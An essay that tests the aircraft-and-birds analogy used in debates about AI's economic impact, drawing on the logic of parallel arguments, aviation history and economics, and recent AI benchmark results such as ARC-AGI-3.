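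Whether data efficiency passes the first part of the test depends on the kind of work. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check the answers, so AI companies make up for models' slow learning by having them practise on huge numbers of problems. But a model can't practise running a company a million times, and Patel won't correct ten thousand transcripts to teach it his preferences. Data efficiency therefore looks necessary for AI that takes over most jobs, but less so for AI that transforms the economy by speeding up research, at least in fields where a computer can check the results or experiments are cheap.

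The second part of the test is harder to apply because it requires a forecast. The decades of failure that Kokotajlo mentioned are weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of that time researchers had plenty of unused text and less reason to use it sparingly. They now have a strong reason and have made some progress, but nobody has shown that this progress can continue far enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

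Kokotajlo counted the history of flight as evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon after networks match the brain in size and training, "but it is weak evidence". He wanted someone to study other attempts to build a machine that does what a living thing does, because flight would be a much stronger precedent if it proved typical. Readers have since offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The Sun proves that fusion is possible, and engineers have known for decades which variables matter, but they have not yet built a working fusion power plant.

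## What a parody or an analogy can prove

Flight suggests that a machine can arrive soon after its parts match nature's, and fusion suggests that it can take far longer, so neither settles a forecast about AI. Guzey's parody is an objection to an argument rather than a forecast, so it only has to show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion somewhere else.

### How one argument refutes another

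The writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since nearly all heroin addicts had begun with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all had also begun by drinking water, so by the same reasoning water is a dangerous drug. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, uses the exchange to explain a common method of refutation, in which the critic keeps the core of an argument and changes the rest until the result is plainly absurd.

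Heidelberger's reply shows that the earlier habits of heroin addicts aren't enough to establish what caused their addiction. It doesn't show whether marijuana leads to heroin. More generally, Juthe (2008) argues in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that a parallel argument refutes someone's reasoning for a thesis, not the thesis itself. The strength of the refutation depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, the invented argument's premises are true, and its conclusion is false.

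The critic doesn't even have to know what has gone wrong. Juthe takes an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who imagined a general reasoning about an enemy army. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, the general's own army must withdraw or be wiped out. It must not be wiped out, and it must not withdraw, because that would let down its allies. So the enemy is not advancing. Mackie's target was an argument for the existence of God that seemed valid and had plausible premises. Anyone can see that the general is making a mistake, and therefore that the argument for God contains one too, before finding the unstated premise responsible. (Juthe thinks it is the idea that what we have reason to do can settle what the facts are.)

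### The two arguments side by side

The argument from missing abilities also has a premise that people usually leave unstated, in line 3.

| Line | About aircraft | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aircraft cannot perch or hunt. | The system cannot do X. |
| 2 | Birds can, and both belong to their general competence. | People can do X, and X belongs to their general competence. |
| 3 (usually unstated) | Only a machine with birds' general competence could transform war or travel. | Only a system with people's general competence could transform the world. |
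| 4 | Therefore aircraft cannot transform war or travel. | Therefore this system cannot transform the world. |

Suppose a sceptic offers only the first two lines as a reason for the fourth. For aircraft, the first two lines are true but the fourth is false. So the first two lines aren't enough to establish the fourth, and they wouldn't be even if AI turned out to be a disappointment.

With line 3 added, both arguments are valid, but the aircraft version fails because its line 3 is false. That doesn't make line 3 of the AI version false, since it concerns a different machine and a different kind of competence. Aircraft do refute a general rule that someone might use to support the AI version, that no machine transforms anything until it can do what its natural model does. A sceptic who wants to keep line 3 therefore needs a reason specific to AI.

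A more cautious sceptic might say that missing abilities only make a transformation less likely. A single exception can't refute a tendency, but Govier points out that parallel arguments also work against arguments meant only to show that a conclusion is probable. The parallel with planes works here because nearly every machine lacks most of its natural counterpart's abilities, whether or not the machine mattered. Neither a paper aeroplane nor a bomber can perch, for example. If 99% of the machines that changed the world have such gaps, and so do 99% of those that didn't, then finding a gap in a new machine doesn't change the odds that it will change the world.

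The paper aeroplane also shows why we can't use the parody to make predictions. If we put "paper aeroplanes" into lines 1 and 4, the conclusion is true, because they haven't transformed travel and they won't. We can't tell from the parody whether a given AI system is more like the paper aeroplane or the bomber.

### How a sceptic can repair the argument

The obvious repair is to drop the appeal to general competence and say that this particular ability is needed:

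1. The system cannot do X.
2. Transforming the world requires X.
3. Therefore the system cannot transform the world.

This argument is valid, and sceptics have offered serious reasons for its second premise, including Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job and Jones's weak links. The parody doesn't refute this argument, because the aircraft version now needs the false premise "Transforming travel requires perching", and a parallel argument can refute another only if its own premises are true.

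The aircraft analogy now supports the sceptic. Transforming travel requires landing safely, so it is true that a machine that can't land won't transform travel. Juthe notes that a parallel argument can vindicate reasoning as well as refute it, and this one vindicates the form of the repaired argument. Anyone who still rejects that argument has to show that the transformation doesn't need X, that people can supply X, or that engineers soon will. Showing any of these requires facts about AI and about work.

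With this repair, though, a long list of failures is no longer enough, because the sceptic has to argue for each one that something important depends on the missing ability. The sceptic also has to say which transformation is in question. Machines might have to be able to look after toddlers before they could do all the work in an economy, but they don't need that ability to greatly change how firms write software.

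Many people respond to the parody by saying that an AI system isn't an aeroplane. Juthe warns about this kind of reply, because an opponent can always name some difference between two things. He discusses a Swedish newspaper that asked readers who thought privacy mattered only to criminals why they locked the lavatory door. If the newspaper meant this as a parallel argument, defenders of surveillance could say that lavatories are nothing like the internet. But if it meant the locked door as a counterexample to the rule that people with nothing to hide shouldn't mind being watched, defenders would have to state a better rule.

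Critics of AI sceptics can do the same with aeroplanes by asking which rule connects the missing ability to the lack of effect. The sceptic will probably arrive at the repaired argument, which is progress because people can test it. But some sceptics may have no general rule in mind. In *Analogies and Missing Premises*, Govier (1989) resists reading an analogy as an argument with a hidden general premise, and Juthe agrees that a critic who supplies a rule the other person never relied on is attacking a straw man.

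Parody can also make audiences think less of the person using it. Juthe cites research by Bryan Whaley in which audiences judged people who rebutted an argument with a mocking analogy less ethical and less competent than people who made the same point directly. Guzey's eagle and goat may well have pleased readers who already agreed with him but annoyed the people he wanted to persuade.

### Machines as large as people

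A second parody makes it easier to see what the first leaves out. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April Fools' Day, offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human being. The first is that biologists can't explain how the body grows, so nobody can build anything bigger. The second is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it might refer to height, volume, weight or something more complicated. The third is that people can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders, so they are already universally large. The fourth is that our ancestors had good reason to fear large rivals, so the belief in large machines comes from evolution and we can assume it is false. The fifth is that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone, and the sixth is that machines will never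 be large in the sense of "living large". The seventh omits the difficult part of an argument that combines quantum mechanics with Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Each proof imitates something people say about machine intelligence. The conclusion is obviously false, as Juthe's standards require, because cranes are a familiar counterexample. It is less clear whether the proofs are really parallel to the arguments they imitate, and this varies from one proof to the next.

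The proof about meaninglessness fails for size because a container ship is larger than a person by any sensible measure, even though we have no official one. It would also fail for an AI system that was far ahead of people at nearly everything. But today's systems are ahead in some ways and behind in others, so whether one counts as "human-level" does depend on the measure. The proof about people and machines together is weaker for intelligence than for size. Adding a person always adds size, but a weak chess player who overrules a strong program makes the pair play worse.

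Garfinkel and colleagues parody arguments that machines can't surpass people in general, while Guzey parodies the claim that machines can't matter unless they do. Someone could find all seven proofs absurd and still expect little from AI for the next fifty years, or think human-level AI is impossible and still expect enormous effects from less capable AI.

In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues concede that some systems, such as lamp posts, already "appear to exceed human size in narrow dimensions". They are mocking people who dismiss AI's successes as narrow. A lamp post is much thinner than a person, but that doesn't stop it from lighting a street, which takes height.

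Another footnote explains why the proofs are meant to show that supersized machines are impossible, when it would be easier to show that they are unlikely soon. Many academics who worry about such machines already accept the easier claim, but think distant or improbable events are worth preparing for. Pointing out abilities that current AI lacks doesn't answer that kind of worry.

### When a likeness supports a prediction

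Some people draw a stronger conclusion than Guzey's parody supports. They say that aircraft changed the world despite the abilities they lack, so AI will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument: the source resembles the target in certain respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature, or something like it.

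Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge the argument, because many resemblances are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments are too. Aircraft and AI systems likewise both have a natural model and a history of failed early attempts, but these similarities prove nothing, because neither feature made aircraft useful.

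In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The source and target must share observable features. Within the source, those features must be causally connected to the one we want to predict. Finally, no one can have shown that the target lacks the properties or causes that were essential in the source. For example, physicists once compared heat to a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

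Hesse's conditions are a little too strict. They would exclude analogies in mathematics, which involve no causation, and they treat some differences as essential whatever the argument is about. In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha replaced them with two looser conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the predicted one. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

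In one of Bartha's examples, the fact that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the analogy, he would write out the proof about rectangles and look for steps that might fail in three dimensions, rather than consider how much boxes look like rectangles.

For flight, the equivalent of the proof is the reason aircraft changed war and travel. They did well what armies and travellers wanted, and people supplied or worked around whatever they lacked. Aircraft competed with ships and trains, so how they compared with birds didn't affect whether people bought tickets. The parody works because birds resemble people in some ways, but that resemblance doesn't support the prediction about AI, which depends on whether the same reasons hold for AI.

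Some analogies are meant only to show that a conclusion is worth investigating, not that it is probable. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its colour to its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it might also attract lightning, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The analogy with flight at least makes it reasonable to look at what AI systems with missing abilities actually do before deciding that they can't change the world.

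### Where flight and intelligence differ

By Bartha's standard, a difference between flight and intelligence is critical only if it affects the reasons aircraft succeeded.

Flight is a single function with physical measures. An airline can compare speed, range and payload before it buys an aircraft, and a failure to fly is obvious. Intelligence is many functions, test scores measure its usefulness only indirectly, and a legal brief with an invented precedent can look as good as a sound one. It is therefore harder to establish that an AI system is excellent at what its customers want, which counts against the prediction. But almost every kind of work involves some thinking, while an aircraft is useful only where something has to travel through the air, so if AI works well, its effects could spread much further than aviation's.

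Pilots are a more awkward difference. Brooks observes that most flying machines had a human pilot on board for most of the twentieth century, and he expects people to stay involved in applications of AI for many decades. The aircraft that changed the world had general competence on board, in the person flying them, and a sceptic can use this to attack even the parody. But AI systems have people working with them too, so the fair comparison is between an aircraft with its crew and an AI system with its users. In both cases, the machine can lack many abilities as long as people supply them.

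The gain from a machine that needs human help depends on how much human attention it takes. Two pilots can fly 180 passengers, or ninety each. If a programmer has to read every change an AI system makes, or a doctor has to check every diagnosis, the human share of the work is much larger and the gain much smaller. Also, nobody bought planes for their judgement, but people often buy AI to avoid having to judge things themselves. If the AI still needs human judgement, they lose part of what they paid for. The example of pilots therefore fits the transformation of a sector better than that of a whole economy.

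Aviation also differs from AI in that aircraft don't design aircraft, whereas AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. The history of aviation may therefore understate how quickly AI could improve, provided that no bottleneck in AI research slows progress.

The difference that most helps the sceptic is that birds did hardly any of the economy's work. A few pigeons carried messages and a few hawks hunted, so an aircraft that couldn't replace them left almost nothing undone. People do most of the economy's work, and somebody is often paid to do what an AI system can't. That makes a person a sensible standard for AI in a way that a bird never was for aircraft. It also raises the value of success, because a machine that matched an accountant would earn its owner the accountant's fees, which is far more than a machine that matched an eagle would bring in.

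Horses would be a closer analogy than birds in this respect, because horses did work in the economy. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and only a few million by 1960. Tractors and lorries replaced them despite being unable to graze, breed or find their own way home, partly because people had mostly wanted horses for their muscle and had done the steering themselves.

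Finally, flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. This may mean that intelligence is harder to build, which would count against an early date for human-level AI but have no bearing on what AI can do without reaching that level. Even as evidence about dates it is weak, because things that rarely or never evolve can be easy for people to build. No animal has evolved to roll on wheels and axles, but people were making carts more than five thousand years ago. The kind of photosynthesis that plants use seems to have evolved only once, yet ordinary solar panels capture a much larger share of sunlight than crops do. We should also be careful about what we infer from intelligence having evolved once, since any species able to do the counting has to live on a planet where it evolved at least once.

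### Who picks the source

The reader who suggested fusion rewrote the dialogue in Kokotajlo's essay to be about it. In the new version, Longs says that stars are the only known place where fusion sustains itself, and that doing it with anything smaller than the Sun will be difficult. Shorty replies that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, the hot charged gas in which fusion happens. He says a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, should therefore be enough, and if it isn't, engineers just need better magnets. This sounds as sensible as his argument about engines and bird muscle, but Soviet engineers built the first tokamak in the 1950s and there is still no fusion power station.

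Fusion differs from flight in how far the machine has to outdo its natural model. Even at its centre, the Sun produces only about 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap. ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in France, is meant to produce about 500 megawatts from about 840 cubic metres of plasma, roughly 2,000 times as much per cubic metre. The Wrights, by contrast, could fly with an engine about as good as muscle. We can't infer from either case how good an AI system has to be before it is worth using, and the answer is bound to vary from job to job.

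Fusion is the example that counts most heavily against an early arrival of human-level AI, but it also shows that a technology can matter enormously without the ability its developers most wanted. In 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale fusion bomb. The bomb couldn't supply a city with electricity, but it changed military strategy decades before anyone could hope for a working reactor.

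There are so many possible analogies that anyone can find one that suits their view. Brooks says openly of his comparison with aeroplanes and rockets, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." The analogy can't add to the evidence for those beliefs, because he would presumably have discarded one that didn't fit. That doesn't make the beliefs wrong, and he says the analogy captures why other people's forecasts make him uneasy. Kokotajlo's position is a bit better, because he made his guess about engines before he had the data, so the data could have proved him wrong. But the data tested his claim about flight and not his choice of flight as the analogy, which he made knowing that the Victorian sceptics had turned out to be wrong.

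### What a fair sample would contain

Choosing the cases before looking at how they came out fixes this problem. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a similar plan, which starts from a long list of functions, including breathing, liver function, detecting light, producing sound, insulation, adhesion and storing energy. For each function, the researchers would collect the best natural and engineered solutions and ask how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, match it, double it and triple it. A list of functions has an advantage over a list of inventions because it includes things engineers have never managed to do well.

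Someone would also have to decide in advance which machine to pair with which natural model. An eye, for example, could be paired with a camera, a telescope or a smoke detector. A researcher who chose after seeing the results could pick the pairings that made engineers look fast or slow. In *Rhino horns and paper cups*, the biologist Steven Vogel (2000) warns that a resemblance needn't mean that people copied nature or that the shared design is superior, since the same arrangement may have quite different advantages in each setting.

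Vogel (2003), in *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?*, dismisses nature's supposed superiority as a myth, pointing out that even ancient technology had materials that beat those of the living world. But he also denies that nature's technology is simply a worse version of ours. The performance figures alone would not answer the sceptic, because a machine can fall far short of its model and still matter. A dialysis machine keeps patients alive by filtering their blood, although it makes none of the hormones that a kidney makes and ties patients down for hours at a time. A sample for this purpose would therefore need a separate record of what each machine changed.

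Such a sample would probably contain many machines like this, and many others that outperformed nature at something but changed very little. It would contain few that transformed a whole economy. The best candidate is the steam engine, which substituted for muscle even though it couldn't thread a needle or climb a ladder, but historians disagree about how much of Britain's early growth came from steam. The sample would contain no machine with the general competence of a person, or even of a horse. It could therefore show that machines have had large effects without general competence, but not how much larger those effects would have been with it.

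## What aircraft changed and what they left unchanged

Guzey's narrator could not see how flying machines would change war, business or travel. Critics of AI sceptics rightly assume that he was wrong about all three, but they seldom ask what happened to the birds or how large the changes were. Anyone who cites aviation as a precedent for a new industrial revolution needs to know the size of those changes.

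### War

In August 1914 Britain's Royal Flying Corps took about 60 aircraft to France. By the end of the war its successor, the Royal Air Force, had more than 22,000. Aircraft were most useful for observation. Crews photographed enemy trenches and told gunners where their shells were landing, which cavalry scouts could not do once trenches blocked their way through the front. Bombing was still a small part of the war. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain in four years, far fewer than the number of soldiers who died on an average day of the war.

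In the Second World War, by contrast, the warring nations built some 800,000 aircraft, according to Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*. In the Coral Sea in 1942, two fleets fought with aircraft, and their ships never sighted each other. One night in March 1945, American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo, and that August a single bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima.

Aircraft could not hold ground, and this missing ability limited what air power could achieve by itself in war. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 while Allied bombers were attacking the factories, and Allied armies still had to fight their way into Germany. Infantry supplied the ability to hold ground, much as pilots supplied the judgement that aircraft lacked.

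### Mail, passengers and freight

The United States Post Office began regular air mail service between Washington and New York in May 1918. The first pilot to leave Washington flew the wrong way and came down in a field in Maryland. Guzey's narrator says that planes can't navigate by themselves, and pilots in 1918 often failed to navigate them correctly. More than thirty air mail pilots died over the next nine years. The Post Office put up a line of beacons for pilots to follow at night. From 1924 its aircraft carried letters across the continent in about a day and a half, while trains took more than three days.

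The *Annual Review 2026* (2026) of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports nearly five billion passengers and 71.5 million tonnes of cargo for 2025. Radio Generation's *IATA forecasts record passenger traffic amid profit squeeze* (2026) reports a forecast of 5.1 billion passengers for 2026. The passenger figures count journeys, so someone who flies ten times is counted as ten passengers.

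Freight took longer, because for decades flying goods cost too much. The economist David Hummels (2007) calculated in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* that the average price of sending a tonne one kilometre by air fell by 92% between 1955 and 2004, from $3.87 to less than $0.30 in 2000 dollars.

Even at that price, aircraft carry very little trade by weight. IATA's *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025* covers 42 countries that account for 37% of world trade. Aircraft carried 0.8% of their trade by weight but 29.5% by value. The average kilogram sent by air was worth about 70 times as much as the average kilogram sent by sea. Around 60% of products rarely or never go by air, while more than 99% of trade in memory chips does.

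The 29.5% share in 2025 was a record, but the year was unusual. American importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs, and in the first quarter their imports by air rose 81% from a year earlier, while their other imports rose 6%. Companies were also buying equipment for AI. IATA classes 53.5% of air trade by value as AI-related goods, which made up only 7% by weight. Its figures imply that aircraft carried about 18% of the value of trade in all other goods.

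An aircraft is a poor substitute for a ship on most measures, but shippers use it for the small part of trade where speed is worth the money. This recalls Armer's comparison of a jet, a ship and a jeep. How much aviation changed trade depended on how many goods were valuable enough per kilogram to fly, and that number grew as flying became cheaper and factories began to make things like memory chips.

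### What faster flights did for invention

Totals like these don't show what would have happened without aircraft. Rich cities have more flights than poor ones, but that may be because richer people fly more. To find out what flights cause, researchers need a change in air travel whose cause lies outside the places it affected.

Pauly and Stipanicic (2021), in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, studied the arrival of jets in the United States. They digitised the flight schedules of six airlines that carried 75% of domestic passengers and worked out the fastest route between every pair of airports. Between 1951 and 1966, the travel time from New York to San Francisco fell from 11 hours to 5 hours and 35 minutes. For places more than 2,000 km apart, travel time fell by 41% on average. About 90% of the change came from faster aircraft and 10% from new routes, since a federal regulator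 controlled fares and which airlines could fly where. Aircraft of the time mostly carried people rather than goods, so any effect of faster flights probably came from people meeting.

They measured the spread of knowledge by how often one company's patents cited another's. Their model has two parts:

new patents in place i = (firms' own skill and inputs) × (access of i)^ρ

access of i = sum over places j of (patents held in j) × (travel time from i to j)^β

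A negative β means that knowledge spreads less well over long journeys, and a positive ρ means that firms invent more when they can reach more knowledge. To estimate β, the study followed the same pairs of research establishments over the years and compared changes in citations with changes in travel time. It then used that estimate to calculate each place's access to knowledge and find ρ.

Shorter journeys raised citations by 2.4% overall and by 6.9% between places more than 2,000 km apart. That 6.9% is about a third of the actual increase at that distance, though a later abstract of *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* lowers the share to 30%. Patenting also grew faster in the South and West than in the older industrial regions, and better access explains 35% of the difference.

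Airlines may have put their first jets on routes where business was already growing, so Pauly and Stipanicic recalculated travel times as if the routes had never changed and every route used the average aircraft of the year. These times depend only on the national spread of jets, not on decisions about particular routes. Using them hardly changed the results.

Their largest figure, an estimate that better access to knowledge accounts for 79.5% of the yearly growth in patents, deserves more caution. They estimated ρ by comparing establishments after allowing for national trends, and this can't easily separate new inventions from inventions that would otherwise have happened somewhere else. The comparison is good evidence that jets changed where Americans invented things, but weaker evidence of how much jets increased the total number of inventions.

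In *Long-Range Growth*, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2018) found that cities just under 6,000 miles apart are much more likely to have a direct flight than cities just over 6,000 miles apart. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study of 819 cities attributes this to rules for flights of more than 12 hours. Nothing else about a city is likely to change at 6,000 miles, so the rules come close to an experiment. Cities with better air links grew brighter at night in satellite images, a sign of more economic activity, and had more business ties abroad. But capital went mostly from rich countries to middle-income ones, not to poor ones, and they found that air links increased inequality between places.

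### Growth before and after flight

If aviation had transformed the whole economy, growth should look very different before and after it. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones gives American growth per person before and after 1929, when commercial aviation was still tiny. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*, a set of university course notes, divides the record at 1910 instead.

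| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *The Facts of Economic Growth* | 1.76% a year (1870–1929) | 2.23% a year (1929–2007) |
| *Notes and Comments* | 1.80% a year (1840–1910) | 2.28% a year (1910–2012) |

Growth was faster afterwards by about half a percentage point on both counts. Over the 78 years to 2007, that difference made Americans about 43% richer than they would have been at the earlier rate. But electric motors, cars, antibiotics, computers and mass schooling also contributed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's list of the inventions behind 150 years of roughly 2% growth, of which airplanes are one.

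The timing doesn't suggest a large role for aviation either. *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025) compiles decade averages of growth per head from official data. Growth peaked at 2.96% a year in the 1960s, when airlines were switching to jets. It fell to 2.04% in the 1970s and to 0.82% by the first decade of this century, even though people flew more in each of those decades than in the one before.

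However, the comparison can't show that aviation did nothing for growth. Without any new inventions, growth would presumably have slowed, and each great invention of the century may have helped keep it near 2%. A depression and two world wars also affected American growth, and we can't compare it with what would have happened without aircraft.

Airline revenue gives a better, though rough, idea of aviation's economic value. Airlines expect revenue of $1.165 trillion this year, about 1% of world output. If their customers would pay up to three times current prices, aviation is worth about 2% of output to them beyond what they pay. Spread over a century, a 2% gain adds about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, too little to detect in the national accounts. Most of the gain goes to passengers and shippers rather than to airlines, whose net margin was only 4.2% in 2025, according to IATA.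 The calculation leaves out whatever aviation added to invention, so the true figure is higher, perhaps several times higher, but it would have to be far higher to resemble an industrial revolution.

Aviation therefore clearly transformed war, long-distance travel and part of trade, which is enough to support the parody. But aircraft are not a precedent for the claim that AI with large gaps could change the growth rate of the whole economy.

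### Wingbeats and energy

Birds are still better than aircraft at several things, though not always the ones that Guzey's narrator picks. His wingbeat figures, three a second for birds and 0.3 for aircraft, are both far too low. A hummingbird, one of his own examples, beats its wings about 50 times a second, and RoboBee, an insect-sized machine from Harvard University, manages about 120. His claim that birds can stay up longer is better supported. Common swifts can spend ten months in the air, feeding on insects as they go, while the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone made by Airbus, came down in 2022 after 64 days.

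The claim in *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* that birds use "orders of magnitude less energy" is harder to judge. AI Impacts (2020), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, compared two animals with ten machines on two measures. The first is the weight moved times the distance, divided by the energy used. The second is the same without the weight. These are some of its middle estimates, except for the Zephyr, for which it gives a single figure.

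| Flier | Weight × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

On the first measure, the albatross is about fifty times as efficient as the Wrights' aeroplane, so the claim would have been fair in 1903. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* puts the albatross's advantage over a jumbo jet at between two and eight times. The project first concluded, in *Flights of wonder*, that "Evolution mostly won." Two years later it added the Zephyr to its table and concluded that the engineers had won on the first measure.

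The Zephyr probably doesn't settle anything. In still air, a flier's score on the first measure can't exceed its lift-to-drag ratio divided by the strength of gravity, 9.8. A score of 111.7 would require a ratio of more than 1,000, and the best gliders reach about 70. The figure must leave out most of the sunlight the Zephyr collects, and AI Impacts says it didn't count energy gained this way. It was just as generous to the albatross, which gets much of its energy from the wind. If the bird has a ratio of about 20 and its muscles turn a quarter of its food into work, it would score about 0.5 without the wind, close to the jumbo jet's score.

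On the second measure, the monarch butterfly beats the 747 by a factor of more than 100 million. But a monarch weighs about half a gram and can't carry passengers, so its advantage is of no use to an airline. The Wrights' poor score on the first measure didn't matter much either, because petrol was cheap and the engine was light enough for its power.

### Landing on a branch

Hayes and Ford doubted in 1995 that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch. Flapping machines seemed to face even greater obstacles. Invention & Technology explains that muscles pull while engines turn a shaft, so a flapping aircraft needs heavy machinery to convert one motion to the other. It also suggests that the controls alone would require a substantial computer. Propellers, which have no counterpart in birds, avoid both problems.

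Small electric motors and computers weighing a few grams have since made the problems easier, at least for small machines. Roderick, Cutkosky and Lentink (2021), in *Bird-inspired dynamic grasping and perching in arboreal environments*, gave a four-rotor drone a pair of legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's. It landed on branches and caught thrown objects. Zufferey and colleagues (2022), in *How ornithopters can perch autonomously on a branch*, landed a flapping robot on a branch. The robot weighs 700 grams, corrects its aim with an optical sensor as it approaches, and has a claw that closes on the branch within 25 milliseconds.

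Engineers have now built small drones that can perch, one of the best-known abilities that aircraft lacked. Perching may make a drone useful for watching wildlife or inspecting structures, because it can switch off its motors and save its battery while it observes. But airlines still move people and goods as they did before, which is strong evidence that the inability to perch was not holding aviation back.

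### What became of bird jobs

Pigeons lost their work as messengers mostly to machines that don't fly. In 1850 Paul Reuter, who later founded the news agency, used pigeons to carry share prices across a gap in the telegraph network between Aachen and Brussels. He stopped the following year, when a new line closed the gap. The telegraph could replace the pigeons without having any of their abilities because Reuter's customers only wanted the prices.

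Armies kept pigeons for much longer, because shells cut telephone wires and early radios were heavy and unreliable. Britain used around 200,000 pigeons in the Second World War. The American army closed its pigeon service in 1957, and the Swiss army kept its pigeons until the 1990s.

For part of that time, pigeons and aircraft worked together, as Guzey's narrator suggests they might. During the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871, balloons carried pigeons out of the city because nobody could steer a balloon back in, and the pigeons flew home with messages on tiny photographs. British bombers carried pigeons in the Second World War. When one aircraft came down in the North Sea in 1942, a pigeon named Winkie flew home, and her arrival helped rescuers find the crew. This use of pigeons lasted only until radios improved.

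Hawks lost most of their work when hunters took up guns, long before aeroplanes. People still fly hawks for sport, and UNESCO lists falconry as part of the world's cultural heritage. They also use hawks to drive other birds away from crops, rubbish tips and airports. Aviation therefore created some work for birds. Kennedy Airport in New York, for example, hired falconers in the 1990s to keep gulls away from its aircraft.

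A machine can now do some of that job too. In *Deterrence of birds with an artificial predator, the RobotFalcon* (2022), Storms and colleagues tested a remote-controlled aircraft built and painted to look like a peregrine, and it cleared flocks from fields within minutes. The machine has to resemble a falcon to frighten real birds, and it comes close to passing Puffin's Tern Test.

Aircraft took work from trains, ships and cavalry, but very little from birds. They also created new traffic. In 1957 about a million people crossed the North Atlantic by sea and about a million by air. If aircraft had only taken over the journeys people already made by ship, traffic today would be a few million a year at most, but it is tens of millions. Some of the increase comes from larger and richer populations, but most of it consists of trips that nobody would make if they took five days each way, such as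 a weekend in New York or a meeting in London. Similarly, hardly anyone sent roses between continents before aircraft could deliver them fresh.

A forecaster in 1903 who listed existing tasks and asked which ones an aeroplane could take over would have missed most of what aviation became. Estimates of AI's effects that start from existing tasks, such as Acemoglu's 5%, could go wrong in the same way, as he partly acknowledges when he discusses new products. But airlines' revenue already includes the new journeys and new trade, and it is still only about 1% of world output.

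## What AI systems with known gaps have done

Aviation was more than a century old when engineers built small drones that could perch, and airlines carried on as before. In a few years, AI systems have gained several of the abilities that sceptics said they lacked, though others are still missing. For each ability, we can ask whether AI now has it and whether AI had large effects while it was missing.

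Convincing conversation is the oldest example. Hayes and Ford thought in 1995 that computers might never be capable of it, and AI had large effects without it. In the 2010s, for instance, programs that couldn't hold a conversation chose which posts and videos billions of people saw. But few people used AI on purpose until it could talk. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product that depended on conversation, in November 2022, and in October 2025 the company said that 800 million people were using it every week.

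### Two gaps that closed quickly

The ARC Prize foundation publishes tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), said that the next test, ARC-AGI-3, would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning, memory and the ability to acquire goals. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), concluded from a preview of the test that even systems good at static reasoning "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence".

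ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who between them solved every one, and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed on each level. The test compares the number of actions an AI system takes with that median, so a system that reaches the goal with many wasted actions scores badly. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%.

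In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under a second set of conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even at games that AI could finish. For five years, most systems had scored below 20% on the first test in the ARC-AGI series.

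The test conditions accounted for part of the missing ability. A harness is the software that shows a model each situation and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize now also tests models this way in its Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 99.9%. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% there, far more than at full effort in the Standard harness.

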